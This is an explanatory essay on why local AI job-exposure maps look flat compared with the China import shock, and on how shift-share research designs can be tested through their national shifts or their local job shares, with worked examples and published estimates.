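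Office work is so common that an area's share of it can't be many times the national share. If a group of jobs makes up a fraction s of national employment, its share of an area's employment can be at most 1/s times the national share, because it can't exceed 100%. For a group that makes up 5% of workers, the limit is 20 times the national share. EIG's broadest group of AI-exposed workers, those in occupations where AI could do at least half the tasks, makes up 27% of the workforce, so the limit is 3.7 times.

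Areas without a technology industry still have hospitals, schools, shops and town halls, which all employ office staff. Digital Planet estimates that 18.3% of jobs in the information sector are at risk from AI, compared with 3.6% in health care and social assistance. But health care is so much larger that it accounts for more of the projected losses, with 819,000 jobs compared with 522,000 in information.

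A simple example shows how this flattens the map. Suppose office jobs have an exposure score of 0.60 and all other jobs score 0.20. An area's exposure is then:

exposure = 0.20 + 0.40 × office share

An area where 40% of jobs are in offices has an exposure score of 0.36, and an area where 60% are in offices has a score of 0.44. The second area has 1.5 times the office share of the first but only 1.2 times the exposure. If non-office jobs scored zero, as most jobs did in the trade case, the second area's exposure would also be 1.5 times the first's.

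### Why a flat map makes effects harder to detect

Researchers estimate local effects by comparing places, so they need exposure to differ between places. In a simple regression, the standard error of the estimated response β, a measure of its uncertainty, is approximately:

standard error of β ≈ σ / (√n × spread of exposure)

Here σ is the typical size of employment changes that exposure does not explain, n is the number of areas, and the spread is the standard deviation of exposure across areas. Halving the spread doubles the standard error. A researcher would need four times as many areas to make up for it, and the United States has only about 600 commuting zones.

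EIG's figures allow a rough estimate of how much job losses would differ between places. Suppose the average zone has the national share of exposed workers, and one exposed worker in ten loses a job. For Chinese imports, 5% of workers are exposed in the average zone and 29% in the top ten zones, so employment falls by 0.5% and 2.9%, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. For AI, 27% of workers are exposed in the average zone and about 32% in the top ten, so employment falls by 2.7% and 3.2%, a gap of 0.5 points.

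In this example, AI destroys more than five times as many jobs nationally, but the gap between zones is less than a quarter as large. A regression across zones would capture only the gap, because the period constant γ would absorb the loss common to all zones. A small local effect would therefore be weak evidence that the national effect is small.

Errors in the data also matter more when true exposure varies little. A two-point error in a metro's score is minor if scores range from 0 to 60, but not if most lie within a few points of 44. Gadsden, Alabama, has one of the five lowest scores on Indeed's list, at about 41, only three points below the average.

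### How far the ratio depends on the measure

Other published measures give somewhat higher ratios for AI, though none comes close to 5.8.

| Measure | Most exposed | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese import growth | Top ten commuting zones | Average zone | 5.8 |
| AI task ratings, by zone | Top ten commuting zones | Average zone | 1.2 |
| AI-exposed skills in job postings | Top ten metros, 52 | Average metro, 44 | 1.2 |
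| AI task ratings, by metro | San Jose, 43% | All metros, 35% | 1.2 |
| Projected job loss from AI | San Jose, 9.9% | All jobs, 6.2% | 1.6 |
| AI-exposed jobs whose holders would struggle to adapt | Highest metro, 6.9% | National average, 3.9% | 1.8 |

The projected losses come from Digital Planet's index. The San Jose figure appears in *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index*, an announcement from The Fletcher School, the Tufts University school that houses the programme. The ratio is higher here because more of the index's scores are close to zero, which makes it more like a measure of import exposure. The index puts 38% of workers in occupations that AI will barely touch, and more than half of computer programmers and writers at risk. The last row covers a narrow group of occupations, which also leaves more room for differences between places.

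A ratio also depends on where zero falls on the scoring scale. Adding ten points to every occupation's score would lower the ratios between areas but leave the gaps between them, and the estimated β, unchanged. So the 1.2 figure describes how unevenly job losses will fall only if losses are proportional to exposure. If AI displaces workers only in occupations where it can do nearly all the tasks, the losses could be much more concentrated than the scores. EIG found that its comparison of exposed workers held wherever it set the cutoff for high exposure. A comparison of places could still change with the cutoff, because the few workers above the strictest one could be highly clustered.

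A cutoff can change local figures a lot without changing how places rank. Clanked (2026), an unsigned website that maps AI exposure, matches Brookings' figure of 43% for San Jose but puts Las Vegas at 22.5%, compared with Brookings' 31%. According to the site, the gap comes from occupations very close to the cutoff and from its newer employment data. San Jose's exposure is 1.4 times that of Las Vegas in Brookings' figures and 1.9 times in Clanked's.

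The choice of average also affects how evenly AI exposure appears to be spread. EIG compares the top zones with the average zone, and its education comparison counts each zone equally regardless of population, which gives small rural zones a lot of weight. On the earlier Brookings map, San Jose's exposure is 1.2 times the metropolitan average but 1.4 times the average elsewhere. Most Americans work in metropolitan areas, so comparing the top zones with the typical worker's zone would probably make AI exposure look even more evenly spread.

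Counting each zone once also hides how many workers the top zones contain. Indeed's top ten includes Los Angeles, New York, Washington and San Francisco. Digital Planet projects that New York will lose more than 600,000 of the 9.3 million jobs it considers at risk, and that five large states will account for four in ten losses. These totals are high mainly because the places are large.

Bhaskar Chakravorti, who chairs Digital Planet, disagrees that AI job losses will be spread out. He told Fortune (2026) that 14 knowledge-driven metros, from San Jose to Raleigh-Durham and Boston, face 3.6 times the job loss. He must be comparing them with safer places or comparing total numbers of jobs, since no metro in his own index has more than 1.6 times the national rate. His figures are therefore compatible with EIG's. Exposed office jobs are numerous in a few large metros but also common almost everywhere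 else.

### Professional hubs and clerical towns

A place can have high exposure because it has many software developers and lawyers, or because it has many secretaries and payroll clerks. An average exposure score doesn't distinguish between these two cases. In the invented example from the previous section, professional office work scored 0.60, clerical work 0.70 and production work 0.15. If ten of every hundred jobs in an area change from production to clerical work, the area's exposure rises by 0.055. If they change to professional office work instead, it rises by 0.045.

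Brookings separated the two groups by identifying highly exposed occupations whose workers would also struggle to recover from a layoff, for example because they have little savings or few transferable skills. About 6.1 million people work in these occupations, and 86% of them are women. The largest occupations are office clerks (2.5 million) and secretaries and administrative assistants (1.7 million).

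The map of these jobs looks very different from a map of average exposure. San Jose and Seattle have the greatest concentrations of exposed workers who are well placed to adapt. The vulnerable group's share of employment is highest in smaller metros, particularly in the Mountain West and Midwest. Several are college towns, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma. Others are state capitals, where government offices employ many clerks. These include Carson City, even though Nevada ranks last among the states in Muro and colleagues' analysis.

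Publishing only average exposure would direct attention to Seattle and away from Carson City. That would be a mistake if AI displaces clerks before engineers, but less of one if the weak market for young graduates in exposed occupations turns into wider job losses among professionals. Nobody yet knows which group will lose more jobs, so mapping clerical and professional exposure separately is safer than combining them in one score.

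Metros with the same average exposure can also differ in where their losses fall. Suppose a metro has 500,000 jobs, of which 100,000 are in a downtown office district with an exposure of 0.55 and the rest are in areas with an exposure of 0.30. Its average is 0.35, so it would look identical on the map to a metro where every district scores 0.35. But its losses would fall disproportionately on the downtown district and the cafés and shops that depend on it, while the other metro's losses would be spread evenly.

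Real differences within regions can be large. In Brookings' earlier map, exposure in California ranged from 42.8% in Santa Clara County to 26.7% in rural Mono County. Digital Planet puts 11.3% of jobs in the District of Columbia at risk. The rate for the whole Washington metropolitan area, which includes suburbs in Maryland and Virginia, must be lower, because no metropolitan area in the index exceeds San Jose's 9.9%.

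Social Explorer's *Analyze Artificial Intelligence Exposure and Employment* describes a finer exposure index that goes down to census tracts and block groups, which are neighbourhood-sized areas. The company warns that the results become noisy where there are few jobs or employers. One office moving across the street could change a neighbourhood's score.

### How certain are the boundaries?

Commuting zones avoid some of these problems, but their boundaries depend on how weak a commuting link can be before two counties count as separate labour markets. The grouping procedure defines the distance between two counties as one minus the strength of their link. If 2,000 people commute between two counties and the smaller county has 10,000 workers, the link is 0.20 and the distance is 0.80. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, the current method stops grouping counties at an average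 distance of 0.977, so an average link of just over 2% of the smaller workforce is enough to put counties in the same labour market.

A limit that loose can produce strange groupings. The agency's preliminary 2020 zones put San Diego with three counties near Lake Tahoe, about nine hours away by car. They also grouped two counties on the edge of the Dallas area with Midland, a six-hour drive that bypasses Dallas. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers corrected such cases by hand without recording their rules. The agency planned to fix the worst cases in the final version with a documented method.

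Foote, Kutzbach and Vilhuber (2017), in *Recalculating*, tested how much the uncertain boundaries matter. They added random errors to the 1990 commuting flows, about as large as those that survey sampling could cause, then redrew the zones. They repeated this 1,000 times. On average, more than 5% of the population ended up in a different zone from the one in the baseline map. This probably overstates the uncertainty in the 1990 map, because the error sizes came from a later survey with a smaller sample. The stopping point mattered too, since moving it by just 0.001 added or removed nearly 20 zones.

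Foote and colleagues also re-estimated a simple version of the China regression for the 1990s. Tolbert and Sizer had drawn the original 741 zones by dividing the country into six overlapping regions, because computers in 1996 could not handle all of it at once. Foote and colleagues ran the procedure on the whole country and got 810 zones. With the original zones, an extra $1,000 of imports per worker reduced the share of people in manufacturing jobs by 0.87 percentage points. With the 810 zones, the reduction was 0.66 points, about a quarter less. The effect stayed statistically significant across nearly all of the 1,000 redrawn maps, so there is little reason to doubt that imports reduced factory jobs. But the usual standard errors leave out uncertainty about boundaries and make the estimate look more precise than it is.

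Such errors matter more in an AI study because the differences between places are smaller to begin with. Changing the estimate by a quarter could decide whether researchers detect an effect. Foote and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with many versions of the zones and several stopping points, and they have published the files for doing so.

Uncertainty about labour market boundaries is unlikely to move Silicon Valley out of the top group, since most of a large hub's jobs are in its central counties. The uncertainty is greater for outlying counties that could belong to either of two labour markets. The *Bayesian Spatial Framework for Quantifying Uncertainty in Labor Market Delineation* (2026) provides a method for separating stable cores from these ambiguous edges. A forecaster could use it to report a range of exposure scores for places whose score depends on which neighbour they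 are grouped with.

### Counties, metros or commuting zones

Each unit suits a different purpose, and the table compares them for an AI forecast.

| Unit | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| County | Covers the whole country; shows differences within a metro; often has its own government | Many people live in one county and work in another; occupation data are poor for small counties |
| Metropolitan area | Familiar to the public; good occupation data | Leaves out most rural counties |
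| Commuting zone | Covers the whole country; most people live and work in the same zone | Uncertain boundaries; few people know which zone they live in |

Exposed office jobs are mainly in cities, but researchers also need data from rural areas, which supply many of the low-exposure places used for comparison. A study limited to metros has less variation in exposure. Commuting zones, which cover rural areas as well as cities, are therefore better for estimating effects on local employment. Counties are more useful for deciding where to put a retraining centre, and metros for telling the public what to expect.

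According to the USDA Economic Research Service, a commuting zone doesn't need to contain a city. A forecaster learns little from comparing Manhattan's zone with one made up of several ranching counties unless she accounts for the many other differences between them.

### Where the job is and where the worker lives

When Chinese competition closed a furniture factory, most of its workers lived nearby. Office work is often more scattered. Suppose an insurer's head office in New York buys an AI system to handle claims. The claims department is in Omaha, and one of the clerks the system displaces works from home in rural Kansas. A survey of AI use might record the adoption in New York. Employment data would probably show the lost job in Omaha, and the clerk would look for work in Kansas.

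Akan, Barrero and colleagues (2025), in *The New Geography of Labor Markets*, show that such cases are no longer rare. They used records from the payroll company Gusto, which include home and workplace addresses. For a fixed group of 12,454 employers, the average distance between home and work rose from 15 miles in 2019 to 26 miles in 2024. The share of employees who lived more than 50 miles from work rose from under 4% to nearly 10%. Among people hired after March 2020 it was 12%, so the overall share is likely to keep rising as staff turn over.

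Distant employees are most common in the sectors where Digital Planet expects the greatest losses. The table shows both sets of figures, although the sources define professional services slightly differently.

| Sector | Jobs at risk from AI | Employees over 50 miles from work, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 18.3% | 30% |
| Finance and insurance | 16.5% | 16% |
| Professional services | 15.6% | 20% |
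| Manufacturing | 4.3% | 6–7% |
| Construction | 2.9% | 5% |
| Accommodation and food | 0.6% | 3% |

If an information company in San Francisco cut 1,000 jobs in line with these figures, about 300 of those workers would live more than 50 miles away. The true number could be higher, because Akan and colleagues found that distant employees leave shrinking firms at higher rates than those who live nearby. The gap in departure rates was 0.2 percentage points at firms that shrank by 1% to 2% in a month, and 3.3 points at firms that shrank by 14% to 15%. The pattern remained after they accounted for age, sex and time in the job. However, departures include people who quit, so the gap doesn't show that employers chose to lay off remote staff first.

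Employers with several sites cause a related problem because some report a single location for tax purposes, which makes it look as if everyone works there. Akan and colleagues dealt with this by dropping firms where at least a quarter of employees appeared to live more than 50 miles away before the pandemic. Their remaining sample is mostly small firms, with about 30 employees each over the whole period. It may therefore be a poor guide to large insurers and banks, which have offices in many cities and can cut jobs in one because of software they introduced in another.

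Local occupation data usually come from a federal survey of employers. Clanked's *Methods* (2026) notes that this survey counts jobs at the employer's site and leaves out the self-employed. It therefore places the Omaha claims department in Omaha but misses freelance writers and designers, who do some of the work most exposed to AI. Household surveys include these freelancers and record where they live.

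Most people used to live and work in the same commuting zone, so at that level the choice between workplace and residence data mattered less. Remote work weakens that assumption. Full days worked from home rose from 7% of paid workdays in 2019 to 26% in 2025, according to Akan and colleagues. The zones are slow to reflect this change, and the preliminary 2020 version uses commuting data from 2016 to 2020, mostly from before the pandemic.

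The choice between workplace and residence data depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. Workplace data are better for predicting payroll employment, demand for office space or the number of customers at downtown cafés, while residence data are better for unemployment and household income. If she calculates exposure from workplaces and then looks for higher unemployment in the same area, she will miss the remote workers who lose their jobs but live elsewhere. Those workers will also slightly raise unemployment in the areas used for comparison. Both errors make the estimated effect of AI too small.

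## Testing the design through its national shocks

Even if a forecaster gets the boundaries and addresses right and finds that the most exposed areas lost more jobs than the rest, she can't be sure that AI was the cause, because San Jose differs from Gadsden in many ways besides its exposure score. To trust her estimate of β, she needs some part of the shift-share measure to be unrelated to everything else that affected local employment.

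Economists can justify such an estimate in two ways, one based on the national shifts and the other on the local job shares. *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2020) sets out the first. It requires many national shifts that are as good as random, but it doesn't require the local job shares to be random.

If a government drew lots to decide the size of each industry's subsidy, towns with many high-skill industries might be unusual in many ways, but they would be no more likely than other towns to have industries that drew large subsidies. A town's average subsidy, weighted by its job mix, would therefore be as good as random too. Borusyak and colleagues describe a real case in Addis Ababa, where a public works programme reached neighbourhoods in random order. Researchers measured each labour market's exposure by the share of its workers who commuted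 from neighbourhoods in the programme, and found that the programme raised private-sector wages considerably.

### What has to be random

Let ε_i stand for everything that affects employment in area i apart from the treatment and the controls. The shift-share measure z_i is a valid instrument if it is unrelated to ε_i across areas:

E[Σ_i e_i z_i ε_i] = 0

Here E means the expected value, and e_i is the weight of area i, such as its share of the population. Replacing z_i with Σ_k s_ik g_k and adding up over areas first turns this into a condition on industries:

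E[Σ_k s_k g_k ε̄_k] = 0

The average share, s_k = Σ_i e_i s_ik, measures how large industry k is in the typical area, and ε̄_k is the average of ε_i across areas, with more weight on areas where industry k employs a larger share of workers. The condition means that industries with large shifts must not be concentrated in places where employment would have done unusually well or badly anyway. Assigning the shifts by lottery would guarantee this, because every shift would have the same expected value whatever was happening in the places where the industry is large.

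The same rearrangement produces an identical estimate of β from a regression with one row per industry instead of one row per area. Each row contains the average change in employment in the places where that industry is large, including jobs in other industries. Splitting the country into more areas therefore adds little information if the number of industries stays the same. With only a few shifts, even random assignment could by chance give the largest ones to industries in declining towns.

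### Checking the China study

In their practical guide, Borusyak and colleagues recommend starting with the experiment a researcher would ideally run. For the China study, that experiment would randomly assign productivity gains to Chinese manufacturing industries. Nobody observes those gains directly, so Autor and colleagues use the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries instead. That growth also depends on demand and competing producers in those countries, so the actual shifts fall short of the ideal.

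Shifts may also be random only among similar industries. If a government favours skill-intensive industries, for example, places with many of them will get larger subsidies. A researcher can then control for Σ_k s_ik q_k, where q_k is the characteristic that influences the shift. If q_k is 1 for skill-intensive industries and 0 for the rest, this sum is the share of local jobs in skill-intensive industries.

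A regression with incomplete shares requires a control even if the shifts come from a perfect lottery. The formula in effect gives service industries a shift of zero. The average shift in manufacturing, based on exports to the eight other countries, was about $7,400 per American worker in the industry. A zone with 30% of its jobs in manufacturing would have an expected exposure of $2,220 per worker, and a zone with 10% would have $740, however the lottery turned out. If manufacturing is also declining for other reasons, the regression will wrongly attribute the first zone's extra job losses to imports.

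The remedy is to control for the sum of the shares, S_i = Σ_k s_ik, which here is the manufacturing share. Two zones with the same sum differ in exposure only because their industries drew different shifts. The average shift also rose from $3,600 in the 1990s to $12,600 after 2000, so the control needs a separate coefficient for each period.

Borusyak and colleagues re-estimated the effect on manufacturing employment with these and other controls. The table shows the change, in percentage points of the working-age population, per $1,000 of import exposure per worker. Every row after the third keeps the separate manufacturing control for each period.

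| Specification | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original controls | −0.60 | 0.11 |
| Manufacturing share from ten years earlier | −0.49 | 0.10 |
| Same control, separate for each period | −0.27 | 0.10 |
| Comparing industries within ten broad sectors | −0.31 | 0.13 |
| Controlling for industries' production methods | −0.29 | 0.13 |
| Using only changes within each industry over time | −0.43 | 0.21 |

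The largest drop comes from treating the two periods separately. After 2000, Chinese imports grew faster and American manufacturing shrank faster, and the original regression attributes much of the faster decline to the imports. The new control removes the effect of anything that affected manufacturing as a whole in either period, such as automation. It could also remove some of the damage done by Chinese competition, if that competition hurt manufacturing as a whole. But two periods are too few to separate that damage reliably from the other causes, so an effect of about −0.3 is easier to defend than −0.6.

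The next check is the effective number of shifts:

effective number = 1 / Σ_k s_k²

The average shares in this formula are rescaled to add up to one. If 100 industries each have 1% of the jobs, the effective number is 100. If one industry has 90% and the others divide the rest equally, the effective number is only about 1.2, because the result depends almost entirely on that industry's shift.

The China study has 397 industries in two periods, or 794 shifts. Their effective number is 192 for manufacturing alone, but 3.5 if services are included as one huge industry with a shift of zero. This is another reason to control for the manufacturing share, which removes the comparison with services from the estimate. Related industries may also have similar shifts, so the effective number can be recalculated after adding up the shares within 136 product groups and across both periods. This reduces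 it to 58, which is still a reasonable sample. Product groups explain only about 7% of the variation in shifts, and broader groupings explain even less.

Balance tests check whether the shifts are related to characteristics they should be unrelated to. Borusyak and colleagues ran 12, and the design passed 10. The shifts were unrelated to five features of industries from around 1990, including wages and investment in computers. The two failed tests showed that zones with more exposure had more foreign-born residents and had gained more factory jobs in the 1970s, though not in the 1980s. Dropping all the original study's local controls, including the foreign-born share, changes the estimate only from −0.27 to −0.31, so the imbalance in immigration probably has little effect on it.

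### When random numbers look significant

In *Shift-Share Designs*, Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018) tested the usual standard errors with a placebo experiment. They kept each industry's actual share of jobs in 722 commuting zones in 1990 and the actual changes in employment from 2000 to 2007, but replaced the shifts for 396 manufacturing industries with random numbers. They repeated this 30,000 times. Random numbers can't affect employment, so a test at the 5% level should find a significant effect in about 5% of the trials.

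With ordinary standard errors, the test found a statistically significant effect of the random shifts in 48.5% of trials. Researchers often allow for links between neighbouring areas by grouping the zones in each state (clustering), but this lowered the figure only to 38.1%. The table also shows Adão and colleagues' results for other sets of random shifts. The outcome throughout is the share of working-age people with a job.

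| Random shifts for | Ordinary | Clustered by state | Corrected | Corrected, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 396 manufacturing industries | 48.5% | 38.1% | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| 20 broad manufacturing sectors | 70.6% | 56.1% | 12.0% | 5.8% |
| 396 industries, plus all other work as one sector | 92.0% | 89.6% | 77.2% | 76.3% |
| 331 occupations | 83.5% | 62.4% | 24.9% | 4.0% |

The usual tests fail because areas with similar job mixes gain and lose jobs together. If people buy fewer houses, a furniture town in North Carolina and another in Mississippi will both lose jobs. The two towns will also get similar exposure scores from any set of shifts, random or not. Ordinary standard errors treat them as two independent pieces of evidence, and clustering by state doesn't help because they are in different states.

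Adão and colleagues' correction adds up the unexplained employment changes for each industry, giving more weight to areas where the industry has a larger share of jobs. If furniture towns all did worse than the regression predicted, these errors accumulate and the standard error rises. If every area has only one industry, the correction is the same as clustering the areas by industry. The strict version calculates the unexplained changes as if the hypothesis under test were true, which makes false findings rarer but usually widens the intervals.

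For the China study, the correction made 95% confidence intervals 24% wider on average, and the strict version made them 65% wider. The original estimate for total employment is −0.77, with an interval of −1.12 to −0.42 when clustering by state and −1.69 to −0.39 under the strict version. The effect is still clearly negative, but its size is much less certain than the original study suggested. These intervals use the original controls. For the smaller manufacturing estimate of −0.27, the corrected standard error gives a range of about −0.46 to −0.07.

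### Why an AI score isn't a lottery

The ideal experiment for AI would be a lottery among occupations. Companies would build good AI tools only for the winning occupations, and researchers would compare places where those occupations are common with places where the losing ones are common.

Nobody assigns AI capability this way. Capability scores rise with education, pay and computer use, because language models work with text on a screen. Rai's comparison with cognitive abilities showed the same pattern.

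Programmers are an example of how the design violates the exogeneity condition. They have a high AI exposure score, so the condition requires that employment in places with many programmers, such as San Jose and Seattle, would not have risen or fallen unusually without AI. But employment there would fall even without AI if technology firms cut hiring because interest rates rose, or if remote workers moved to cheaper areas. Lawyers and analysts also have high scores and often work in the same cities, so the errors for different occupations would tend to add up.

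A balance test, which checks whether capability scores are related to each occupation's schooling, pay and computer use before ChatGPT, would almost certainly detect the problem. A researcher could then control for the local averages of these characteristics, calculated with the formula Σ_k s_ik q_k. But her estimate would then depend on differences between similar occupations, which are often the least reliable part of the scores. For example, Mouchel and colleagues' updated scores reversed the order of court reporters and paralegals, who both do legal support work.

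A score that also reflects other causes can still help predict which areas will lose jobs, as long as those causes persist. It can't show how many of the losses are due to AI, and its predictions may fail if AI improves while interest rates fall.

### Hundreds of occupations, a few separate shocks

In the earlier hypothetical example, the average shares across the two areas are 0.30 for professional office work, 0.15 for clerical work, 0.35 for in-person service and 0.20 for production. The effective number of shifts is:

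1 / (0.30² + 0.15² + 0.35² + 0.20²) = 1 / 0.275 = 3.6

An estimate based on these four groups would rest on fewer than four separate shocks, even with data from 600 commuting zones.

Real datasets list hundreds of occupations, which makes the effective number of shocks look much larger. If each of the four groups contained 100 equally common occupations, the formula would give 364, which would be right if the scores were independent. But if occupations in the same group have nearly the same score, with all 100 professional occupations close to 0.60, for example, each group amounts to a single shock and the effective number is still 3.6. If the scores mainly separate office work from everything else, there are only two groups, with 45% and 55% of the jobs, and the effective number is about 2.

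Adão and colleagues simulated a similar case by giving related industries similar random shifts. When the manufacturing industries were split into two broad groups, and shifts within a group had a correlation of 0.5, the ordinary test produced false findings in 84% of trials. Corrected tests that assumed independent shifts produced them in 58% to 65%. Clustering the industries into 20 sectors lowered the rate only to between 43% and 53%, because the shifts were also correlated across sectors.

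The placebo with 331 occupations also gave discouraging results, even though its shifts were independent. Only the strict correction had an acceptable rate of false findings, and its intervals were extremely wide. Its typical standard error was 27.8, more than three times the actual spread of the estimates, whereas with industries it was only about 10% larger than the actual spread. A likely reason is that many occupations, such as lawyers and accountants, are common in the same places.

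Researchers can check for this problem before estimating anything. They can measure how much of the variation in scores is between the 22 job families rather than within them, then recalculate the effective number with each family as a single group. If most of the variation is between families, the number of detailed occupations is a poor measure of how much evidence there is.

### What the office share leaves behind

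If only office jobs count as exposed, the shares are incomplete, as they were in the China study. Here, the control for the sum of the shares is the office share. The example of four invented metros shows how much of the variation in exposure this control removes.

| Metro | Office share | Average score of office jobs | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.372 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.348 |
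| C | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.248 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.232 |

Without the control, exposure ranges from 0.232 to 0.372, with a standard deviation of 0.061. With the control, the regression in effect compares A with B and C with D. Exposure differs by only 0.024 within the first pair and 0.016 within the second, and the standard deviation falls to 0.010. With one-sixth the spread, the standard error of β is about six times as large, unless the office share also explains much of the change in employment. A researcher would need about 36 times as many metros to recover the lost precision.

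The China study lost much less variation. *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2018), an earlier version of Borusyak and colleagues' paper, reports that controlling for the manufacturing share in each period reduced the standard deviation of the instrument from $1,550 per worker to $1,060. Manufacturing industries differed more in their exposure to Chinese competition than office jobs do in their scores. Competition grew enormously in some industries and hardly at all in others, so zones with the same amount of manufacturing could still have very different exposure.

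The researcher could avoid incomplete shares by scoring every occupation. The shares would then add up to one, and she would no longer need to control for their sum, but most of the variation would still come from comparing office cities with other places. That comparison is valid only if nothing else was affecting office work differently. Leaving out the office share gives her a more precise estimate, but one that probably mixes the effect of AI with the effects of other causes.

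### Where a better shift might come from

One option is to measure the shocks in other countries, as Autor and colleagues did. *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026) gives another example, a study of how foreign doctoral students affect research at American universities. The study measured the supply of students from each country by how many went to host countries other than the United States, which avoids counting students who came because an American department was thriving.

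For AI, a researcher could measure adoption by industry in Germany, Japan and Canada, then combine it with American job shares. This would remove causes specific to the United States, such as a change in how it taxes software firms, but it wouldn't make adoption random. Chinese industries became more productive largely because of reforms in China, which had little to do with American factory towns. By contrast, AI adoption abroad depends on the same models that American firms use, and firms in every rich country are likely to use them first for similar office work. A worldwide slump in technology hiring could also affect both adoption abroad and employment in Seattle.

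Staggered product releases are more promising. Suppose a good coding agent comes out one year, a contract-review tool the next and an accounting tool the year after. A researcher could check whether employment falls in places with many programmers after the coding agent comes out, in places with many lawyers after the contract-review tool, and in places with many accountants after the accounting tool. This compares each occupation with itself over time, so permanent differences in education and pay matter less. The closest equivalent in the China study is the estimate of −0.43 based on changes within each industry. Its standard error is about twice that of the −0.27 estimate. Following occupations over many periods also adds shifts, which helps if there are few occupations to compare.

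As in the China study, the job shares should date from before the shifts. For language models, that means using job data from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

The main weakness is that companies choose what to release and when. They are likely to start with occupations whose employers will pay the most, and hiring in those occupations may be about to change for other reasons. A general chatbot also reaches hundreds of occupations on the same day, which makes it closer to one shock than to hundreds. Firms may take months or years to adopt a tool, so its effects can overlap with the next release's.

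The most credible cases would be releases whose timing had nothing to do with the labour market, such as a tool that a copyright lawsuit delayed by a year, but there may be too few of them. Ten such delays, each affecting a different occupation of the same size, would give an effective sample size of ten, compared with 58 for the product groups in the China study.

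## Testing the design through the local job mix

A researcher who can't defend the national shifts as random can try to defend the local shares instead. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2020) developed this approach and applied it to the China study in their *Online Appendix for Bartik Instruments*. The approach is attractive for AI because it doesn't require many separate shifts. But it requires that, without the shock, employment would have changed by the same amount in more and less exposed areas.

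The simplest case has two groups of jobs. If office jobs have a share s_i in area i and a shift g_1, and all other jobs have a shift g_2, the shift-share measure is:

z_i = s_i g_1 + (1 − s_i) g_2 = g_2 + (g_1 − g_2) s_i

With the scores of 0.60 and 0.20 from the earlier example, this becomes 0.20 + 0.40 × office share. The shifts only set the scale, so every difference between areas comes from the office share. The regression therefore compares employment growth in places with a high share of office jobs and places with a low share.

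Office metros and other places can differ in pay, education or size, as long as they would have grown at the same rate without AI. Suppose office metros would have grown by 3% without AI and other places by 1%. If AI lowers growth in the office metros by two percentage points, both groups grow by 1% and the comparison shows no effect.

### One estimate per industry

With many industries or occupations, each local share can serve as an instrument on its own. Let y_i be the change in employment in area i and x_i its actual exposure, both after removing the effects of the controls. The estimate based only on industry k is:

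β_k = Σ_i s_ik y_i / Σ_i s_ik x_i

Goldsmith-Pinkham and his co-authors showed that the usual shift-share estimate is a weighted average of these separate estimates:

β = Σ_k α_k β_k

α_k = g_k Σ_i s_ik x_i / Σ_m g_m Σ_i s_im x_i

The α_k are Rotemberg weights, which add up to one, although some can be negative. The sum over m in the denominator runs over all industries. An industry gets a large weight if its shift is large and its share is much higher in exposed areas than elsewhere.

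The weights show how much one bad comparison can bias the combined estimate. Suppose an AI study covers only programmers, with a weight of 0.75 and an estimate of −0.8, and clerks, with a weight of 0.25 and an estimate of −0.4. The combined estimate is −0.7. If half of the programmers' −0.8 is due to technology layoffs unrelated to AI, the combined estimate should be −0.4.

Programmers would probably have a large weight in a real study too, because they cluster in a few metros. There are far more clerks, but their share of jobs is similar in most areas. An estimate for "AI-exposed places" could therefore depend mostly on what happened in San Jose and Seattle, and be a poor guide to a state capital with many clerks.

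### Which industries drive the China result

Five of the China study's 397 industries have about half of the weight. The table shows each one's weight and separate estimate, with estimates in percentage points of manufacturing employment per $1,000 of import exposure per worker.

| Industry | Rotemberg weight | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic computers | 0.183 | −0.62 | −1.50 to −0.20 |
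| Games and toys | 0.138 | −0.13 | −0.60 to 0.30 |
| Household audio and video | 0.085 | 0.17 | −0.20 to 1.80 |
| Telephone apparatus | 0.066 | −0.32 | Unbounded |
| Computer peripherals | 0.060 | −0.30 | −1.20 to −0.20 |

Autor and colleagues had stressed labour-intensive goods such as footwear, luggage and toys. Apart from toys, the industries in the table are high-skill and innovative. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that new technology could easily have been the main cause of change in these industries. Computer-making was also concentrated in places with more college graduates, where other trends could have affected factory jobs. The size of the import shifts explains less than 20% of the variation in the weights, so a reader can't identify the influential industries from the import figures.

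However, these five industries don't explain why the overall estimate is as large as −0.60. Their weighted average is only about −0.29, so the other 392 industries average about −0.94.

The next test was whether places with more of each industry in 1980 had already been on a different path. The expected pattern was no difference in manufacturing employment before the shock and a sharp change when it arrived. Toys, audio and video equipment, and telephones did not follow this pattern. The two computer industries fit it better. Places with more of them showed no difference in 1990 or 2000 and a sharp drop by 2007, but they differed significantly in 1980.

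If every share were a valid instrument and imports had the same effect everywhere, different ways of combining the shares should give similar estimates. Four alternative methods gave estimates from −0.21 to −1.94, and formal tests rejected the hypothesis that the different industries' shares give the same estimate. The −1.94 is too imprecise to mean much, but the others still range from −0.21 to −1.13. Either some shares are invalid or imports did more harm in some places than in others. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues treat the gaps between methods as a sign that something in the model is wrong. They add that, under the second explanation, the differences between industries are less worrying than in their standard comparison example, because the estimates for the most influential industries are closer to the overall estimate.

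In his lecture slides, *Canonical Research Designs V* (2023), Goldsmith-Pinkham concludes that the China study doesn't appear to pass the tests based on shares but does appear to pass those based on shifts. Researchers can't assume that an AI study would also pass the tests based on shifts, because AI scores are much harder to defend as random.

### Shares that respond to every shock

Borusyak and colleagues have a more basic objection to using industry shares this way. They call such shares "generic" because an area's share of furniture jobs measures its exposure to anything that happens to the furniture industry. Chinese imports, a fall in house building or a new cutting machine would all affect the same towns. Researchers have used essentially the same employment shares to study both Chinese imports and industrial robots, so each shock could cause errors in a study of the other.

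The objection is weaker for shares that are "tailored" to one shock. Immigration economists, for example, often use the share of an area's residents who came from a particular country, such as Cuba. A sudden wave of Cuban migrants will go mainly to places where Cubans already live, and few other shocks would follow exactly that pattern.

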